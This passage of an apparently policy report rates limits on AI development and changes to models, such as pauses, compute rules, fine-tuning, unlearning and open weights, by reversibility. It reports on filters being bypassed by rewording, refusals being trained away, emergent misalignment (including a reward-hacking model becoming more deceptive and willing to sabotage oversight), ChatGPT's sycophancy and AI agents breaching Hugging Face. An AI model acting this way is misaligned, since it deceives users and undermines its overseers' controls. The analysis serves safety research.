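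The industry's own commitments have not produced such a limit. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model of competing labs, Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering behind AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research compute, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions in the model, so the useful result is the size of the gap between the two scenarios. The rule also maximises only the labs' joint interests, leaving out what customers lose by waiting.

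### Restricting only the most dangerous abilities

A narrower limit would have fewer side effects. In a note for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that most plans for an international AI project would give it control of all frontier development, including work on useful abilities. He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that are above a certain size and meant to produce AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

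He singles out AI research because fully automating it could make progress so fast that there would be little time to deal with anything else. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, with permission and under supervision. A looser version would not require permission but would penalize companies for building a forbidden ability. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to speed up work on helpful abilities, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides.

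MacAskill expects companies to accept this rule more readily than a general ban because they could still make large profits. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they had access to most of the benefits. He thinks the rule can be enforced without defining the forbidden abilities exactly, since laws against financial fraud don't define it exactly either and only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs.

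He himself notes that the rule might miss a dangerous ability, or that someone might train a permitted model further into a forbidden one. A third problem is that much of AI research is software engineering, which many customers pay for. A regulator that wanted to keep AI from automating research might have to restrict ordinary coding tools as well, which would make the limit much broader than it looks.

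IFP, a US think tank, proposes that the government decide beforehand which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to shift resources to spreading existing AI more widely or to making further automation safer. The incentives wouldn't apply before then, which keeps early side effects small, but the threshold has to be roughly right.

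### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. The model covers the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At any moment, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI) arrives is

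[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the lab's best model. The term h is the danger of having such a model in the world for a month, and k is the danger of each step up in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising S by ln 2 (about 0.69) halves the danger.

In Gan's scenario, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The regulator promises that the monthly rate for all companies combined will never exceed 0.0492, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake the lab.

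Without any safety knowledge, the danger from having the final model in the world would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. With every chip devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The lab has 30 months, but it also has to develop the model in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central value, the lab can't keep both promises under any policy.

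Gan's solution is to study safety first and delay the planned capability research by a year. For 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research and builds nothing stronger. Its computing power quadruples in that time. The lab had planned to use half its computing power for capability research, so it can now follow exactly the same path a year late with only an eighth. The other seven-eighths go to more safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

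The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the central value, a threshold Gan calls the policy's productivity bound. At that bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years but only 13% over five years, because computing power grows so quickly that most of the value comes in the later years.

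The 8% and the 75% assume different levels of productivity. The 75% applies at the central value, and the risk at full speed would be even higher at the lower bound. If the regulator could be sure of the central value, a version with 7.5 months of learning would lose less, only 4.1% of five-year services, and also leave a risk of 8%.

The inputs behind these percentages are judgements, not estimates from data. The AI Futures Project supplied five of them: the 18 months, the 75%, a 40% chance of catastrophe under a cap on risk, the number of companies, and the year of allowable delay. It offered its risk figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard AI is to align. Gan assumed the rest, then set the central productivity so that a 12-month pause would produce the project's 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces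 the danger. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median chance of catastrophe is much lower, at 5% to 10%.

The policy depends heavily on whether early safety research still helps with later models. If it does, the policy needs research productivity only 21% above the minimum that any policy would need. If half of the knowledge became useless over the takeoff period, the policy would need 2.2 times the minimum. The choice between an early and a late pause also depends mainly on how well early research holds up. When Gan assumes that knowledge fades by half and that stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. The late pause is only slightly better, leaving a 27% chance of catastrophe compared with 30% for the early one.

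Gan also tested rules based on the AI Futures Project's options under ten different assumptions about how safety research works.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 percentage points |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Older models for AI research | Anything from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |
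| Ceiling on monthly danger | Anything from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |

In this model, at least the direction of the first two effects is fairly predictable, because both rules move computing power into safety research early. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models.

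Rules that fix how companies use their computing power make the delay predictable, but the remaining danger depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling on danger limits the danger directly, and the delay then depends on that productivity. It would delay milestones by up to 12 months if productivity matches the central estimate, up to 25 months at half that estimate and up to 52 months at a quarter.

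Gan treats overhang differently from felipecalerof. In Gan's analysis, if safety research yields nothing, a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because it resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab is then waiting with a more dangerous model.

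The disagreement is about the value of a month in the critical window. felipecalerof treats it mainly as time to prepare, though he accepts that waiting without useful work could increase the danger of theft and misuse. In Gan's example nobody can prepare, so the month only adds exposure to danger. The result also assumes that making a given capability gain quickly is no more dangerous than making it slowly. If it is more dangerous, the fast catch-up after a pause could add risk, as felipecalerof fears.

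### Data-centre moratoria

A moratorium on new data centres is easy to repeal but slow to recover from, because the centres it blocked still take time to build. It is also slow to take effect, because existing centres can continue to train models. It limits frontier development only when that development outgrows them.

A moratorium would have broad side effects. felipecalerof objects that it would affect everyday use of AI as much as training and research. It would hold back weaker systems that pose little danger and could help institutions get used to AI, and it would also affect specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold. The kinds of loss are fairly predictable, but their size depends on how short of computing power the industry already is.

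A moratorium would reduce the part of an overhang that comes from new hardware, but it would undermine a policy like Gan's, in which the lab can replay development with a small share of its computing power only because that power has quadrupled. Without that growth, the replay would still take half of the lab's computing power, leaving much less for safety research and customers. If governments combined the two measures, each would probably change the effects of the other.

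### An international halt

An international halt removes the problem of foreign rivals and could last much longer than a domestic pause. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement could gain years, potentially decades. At least the United States and China would have to join, and they would have to agree on inspectors as well as rules. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, since neither could otherwise verify how the other was using its chips.

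A halt on AI development could collapse if one major power left the agreement, but a halt that nobody can leave might last forever, which is the danger Bostrom describes. The AI Futures Project warns that years of unused computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolves. Its plan for an international agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that echoes nuclear deterrence.

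The danger also depends on how advanced AI is when countries halt development. *AI breakout time* points out that AI already speeds up the research that produces its successors, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability will take less time than going from 60% to 80%. Halting at 60% instead of 80% would give inspectors more time to catch a violator, but people would have to do without more of the benefits of AI.

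### Where each limit falls

The table lists the limits roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The ratings are judgements that combine how easily someone can lift a limit with how much of its effect would remain, and the last column gives the evidence for them. Reasonable people could rate most of the limits one level higher or lower, but probably could not justify swapping the top and bottom rows.

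| Limit | Who can lift it, and how fast | What remains afterwards | Reversibility (judgement) | Predictability of side effects (judgement) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limit that a company sets | The company, within days | Work that excluded customers could not do | High | High | OpenAI's limit on Astra's cyber features |
| Company's training pause | The company; OpenAI's lasted two weeks and 11 days, with one large run held longer | Lost time and stricter security | High | Medium inside the company, low for rivals | Two pauses at one company, mostly in its own words |
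| Withdrawal of a deployed model | The company, within days if it keeps the model | Disrupted work and weaker trust | High at first, lower as dependence grows | Medium, and better the second time | GPT-4o, withdrawn twice |
| Access limit that a government orders | The government; 18 days for Fable 5 | Lost work and contracts | Medium to high | Low | One order |
| Cap or tax on research compute | A government; fast if an agency can adjust it, slow if it needs a new law | A smaller lead over rivals, and an overhang | Medium | Medium for delay, low for danger | Theory and models, no trial |
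| Data-centre moratorium | The government that imposed it, but construction takes much longer than repeal | Missing computing power | Medium to low | Medium for the kinds of loss, low for their size | Reasoning only |
| International halt | Its members together, or one major power by leaving | Years of lost benefits, and possibly a large overhang | Low | Low | Reasoning and models, no precedent in AI |

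## Where do changes to models and releases of models fall?

Developers want to be able to undo their own mistakes, but when they remove a dangerous ability from a model, they don't want anyone else to be able to restore it. A change to a model therefore needs two reversibility scores, one for the developer and one for everyone else.

The two aims rarely conflict while the developer hosts the model. The developer can keep a copy of the earlier weights and return to them at any time, and customers can only send requests. Once the weights are public, the developer can't correct downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can modify it freely.

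A leak or theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. Bernardi and colleagues mention that the weights of Meta's Llama appeared online one week after Meta offered them to researchers on request. A thief could also take the backup that lets a developer restore a removed ability, so a developer that will never want the ability back may do better to delete the backup.

### Filters around a hosted model

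A filter is software that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks the forbidden ones. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can undo it just by switching it off. Before turning it on, the developer can run it on past requests to estimate how many legitimate ones it will block.

Users sometimes get past filters by rewording their requests, and the developer can then update the filter. But filters give no protection in a downloaded copy, because whoever runs the copy decides what software surrounds it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore warns that developers of open-weight models cannot rely on this kind of safeguard. Bernardi and colleagues note that Mistral published some of its weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

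### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it, for example, to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that dislikes the result can go back to the earlier weights.

Outsiders can easily remove refusals taught in this way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can consistently undo existing safeguards with several hundred steps of further training or fewer, where a step is one update of the weights. This is probably because fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer of new behaviour and leaves the underlying abilities in place. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model for harmless work.

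Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, nor did models trained on insecure code that the requests presented as teaching material, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend partly on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

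In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions, and another model graded the answers for malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a quick look through the training data might miss the more harmful set.

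The effect was much weaker with less artificial data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

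Measurements of the effect are also fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which measured misalignment shifted substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Emergent misalignment seems easy to suppress, but suppressing it may not remove its cause. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it in the model trained on insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), however, editing the weights after fine-tuning left the tendency in place, whereas blocking a particular pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. If the developer still has the earlier weights, restoring them is safer than retraining the model or editing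 its weights.

Before 2025, few people would have predicted that changing a model could lead it to recommend bank robbery. Developers can now test for this side effect, which makes it more predictable, but the next one may be just as surprising.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT rollback

OpenAI had a milder surprise with an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

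| Date in April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins to roll out the update |
| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI took less time to reverse the update than to notice the problem. It still had the old version and controlled access, as it did when it brought back GPT-4o that August. If OpenAI had published the update's weights, it could have offered a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

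OpenAI's tests had not predicted the side effect. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Each part of the update had looked beneficial on its own. One part rewarded the model for answers that users rated with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

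OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and said it would let behavioural concerns block a launch even when the metrics are good. It also warned that its evaluations won't catch every problem. The rollback could not retract the advice ChatGPT had already given people, some of it on deeply personal matters.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to make a model lose particular knowledge. It usually minimises

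loss on the material to forget + w × loss on the material to keep

The first loss falls as the model stops reproducing the unwanted material. The second stays low as long as the model still handles ordinary text well, and a larger weight w better protects its other abilities. The developer can reverse the procedure by restoring the model weights it saved beforehand.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods intended to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured removal with multiple-choice questions and with written answers, which another model compared with the correct ones. They also tested general ability and how much of the knowledge returned after further training.

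Two of the methods show why multiple-choice questions are not enough. NPO trains the model away from its original answers, and RMU scrambles its internal representation of the forbidden subject. Both brought multiple-choice accuracy close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Share of written answers that contain the correct one (0.70 before unlearning) | 0.02 | 0.16 |
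| Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.46 | 0.60 |

RMU struck the best balance of the twelve methods between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping general ability. NPO looks better at removal if one considers only written answers, but in the example that Fan and colleagues print, the NPO model's answer was one meaningless string repeated over and over. The model had lost some of its ability to write along with the dangerous knowledge.

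None of this knowledge was reliably removed. Further training on unrelated tasks brought some of it back, and further training on the forbidden subject brought back more. NPO generally held up better than RMU against training on the forbidden subject but worse against training on unrelated tasks, so a single durability score would be misleading. Methods designed for durability usually lasted longer, but one of them, built on RMU, did markedly worse than RMU on open-ended tasks.

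Larger models may lose less general ability when unlearning is made more durable. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) added a step to fourteen unlearning methods to make them more durable. In models with 1 billion parameters, the step lowered MMLU scores to near chance for three of the methods. In models with 8 billion, scores stayed within 0.03 of their earlier values for eleven of the fourteen. Frontier models are far larger, so these results are only a rough guide to them.

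Damage can also add up over repeated unlearning. A developer that discovers a new dangerous ability every few months might unlearn each one separately. *MLUBench* (2026) tested repeated unlearning on models that handle images as well as text. After four rounds, three common methods had reduced scores on a truthfulness test to zero. A method designed for repeated use lost less than 0.6% in every case tested. So an assessor should ask how often a developer expects to repeat the procedure.

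### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning about a topic by removing documents about it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word).

Their filter worked in two stages. The first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks. A small language model then judged the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document.

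O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public test of knowledge related to biological threats. Anyone could score 46% on its original questions by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the models did not see the options together. The filtered models scored at the level of guessing on that version. They showed no loss in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. Losses seem most likely in harmless biology, because the researchers chose to remove too much training data rather than too little.

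The main result is that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on harmless text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated the rival safeguards in the experiment. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text used to train the models. A well-funded group could train on much more, so the result shows only that restoring the knowledge is expensive.

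The same durability makes filtering harder for the developer to undo. A developer that decides it removed too much has no earlier weights to go back to. It must retrain the model or train it further on the missing data, and either could be slow and expensive.

Filtered models can still use information that someone supplies with a question, which offers an easier way to restore some of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting such a model could connect it to a database for trusted users only. The company could then grant or withdraw access for individual customers without changing the weights.

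In an open-weight model this is a weakness, since anyone can supply the missing information. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, helped. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined supplying the information with further training.

In one of the experiments, the researchers expected that training on false information about biological threats would further reduce the models' knowledge of the subject, but it often raised their test scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better. The people who design an intervention can find it hard to predict even the direction of its effect.

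Filtering probably works better for factual knowledge than for general skills. Documents about dangerous viruses form a fairly distinct group, but the ability to find security flaws draws on ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

### Publishing the weights

Open-weight models come with "no undo button", as *Beyond the Binary* puts it. This permanence also benefits users, because nobody can take a downloaded model away from them. OpenAI took GPT-4o away from its users, and the US government did the same with Fable 5 for 18 days.

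Open release also stimulates innovation, spreads decision-making power and lets outsiders examine models. Much of the research on unlearning in this section depended on public weights. Companies can save money and gain control by running open models themselves. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* mentions these advantages in connection with Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in 2026, and adds that open models can help find vulnerabilities and build defences.

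Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks he overstates this because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can.

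To estimate the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI first fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, since outsiders might do the same. Fine-tuning raised the model's performance, especially in biology, but on average it stayed below o3, a closed OpenAI model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concludes that the release might add some new biological risk but would not significantly advance the frontier. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* now treats such worst-case tests as necessary, because testing only the original model gives a lower bound on what modified versions can do.

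That finding is from August 2025, and newer open models are much stronger. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, used GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This is good evidence of a dangerous ability but weaker evidence of marginal risk, which depends on how many attackers could have done the same without GLM-5.3. Browser makers can also respond by delivering fixes sooner.

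Bernardi and colleagues note that people have used open models to make sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. *Beyond the Binary* reported in February 2026 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The warning is reasonable because months can pass before anyone publishes a stronger model or learns to misuse an existing one.

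### Why withholding and removal are temporary

A developer that keeps its weights private can't stop others from reaching the same capability, because better algorithms and chips make any given level of performance cheaper every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much.

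A tenfold fall in two years means that the cost halved about every seven months, close to the eight months in the estimate Carlsmith cites for computing power. If the cost halves every eight months, an ability that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.6 million in four years, since

100 / 2^(48/8) = 100/64 ≈ 1.6

Running models gets cheaper too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier AI's performance within a year.

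The lag of open models behind closed ones more directly measures how long withholding a model is effective. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open model matching it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that in cyber tests, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes a similar comparison for GLM-5.3.

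| Measure | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

These figures use different tests, so they don't establish a trend. AISI did find that the cyber gap, which was earlier 6 to 10 months, had narrowed. The true gap may be wider than most of the figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum post, compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

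Policy can also change the lag. The United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have made it harder to use their models' outputs to train new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow to nine months as a result. That would give defenders a few more months to prepare.

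The lag affects how an assessor should score an open release. As with any early launch, its effect on access fades once another developer would have published a similar model, but the released copies remain in circulation.

Developers can't use this argument to excuse every release. Only a few of them publish models near the frontier, and each can claim that another would soon have done the same. If all of them held back, the lag would be much longer. An assessor should therefore ask which other developer would have released a model with the same ability, and when.

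The effect of removing knowledge from a model is temporary for the same reason. A filtered model may never regain that knowledge, but this matters less once people can download a comparable unfiltered model. A safeguard that takes outsiders a year to defeat lasts long enough if such a model will appear in seven months. It would need to last much longer if every open developer filtered the same knowledge.

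### Where each change falls

The ratings below are judgements. The middle column applies to people who have the weights, whether through publication or theft.

| Change | How easily the developer can undo it | How easily others can undo it | Predictability of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter around a hosted model | Very easily | Very easily, since the weights come without it | High |
| Fine-tuning | Easily, if it hosts the model and kept the earlier weights | Easily | Low without broad tests, medium with them |
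| Unlearning | Easily, under the same conditions | Fairly easily, depending on the method | Medium, and lower if repeated |
| Filtering of training data | With difficulty, though it can supply the missing information to chosen users | With difficulty, in tests so far | Medium |
| Open-weight release | Not at all | Not at all | Medium if similar weights are public, low if not |

Data filtering is hard to undo, so a ranking based only on the developer's ability to undo a change would put it just above open release. But for a model whose weights will become public, that difficulty is the reason to choose data filtering. As with binding promises, an assessor should record the low reversibility score and count the durability as part of the expected benefit.
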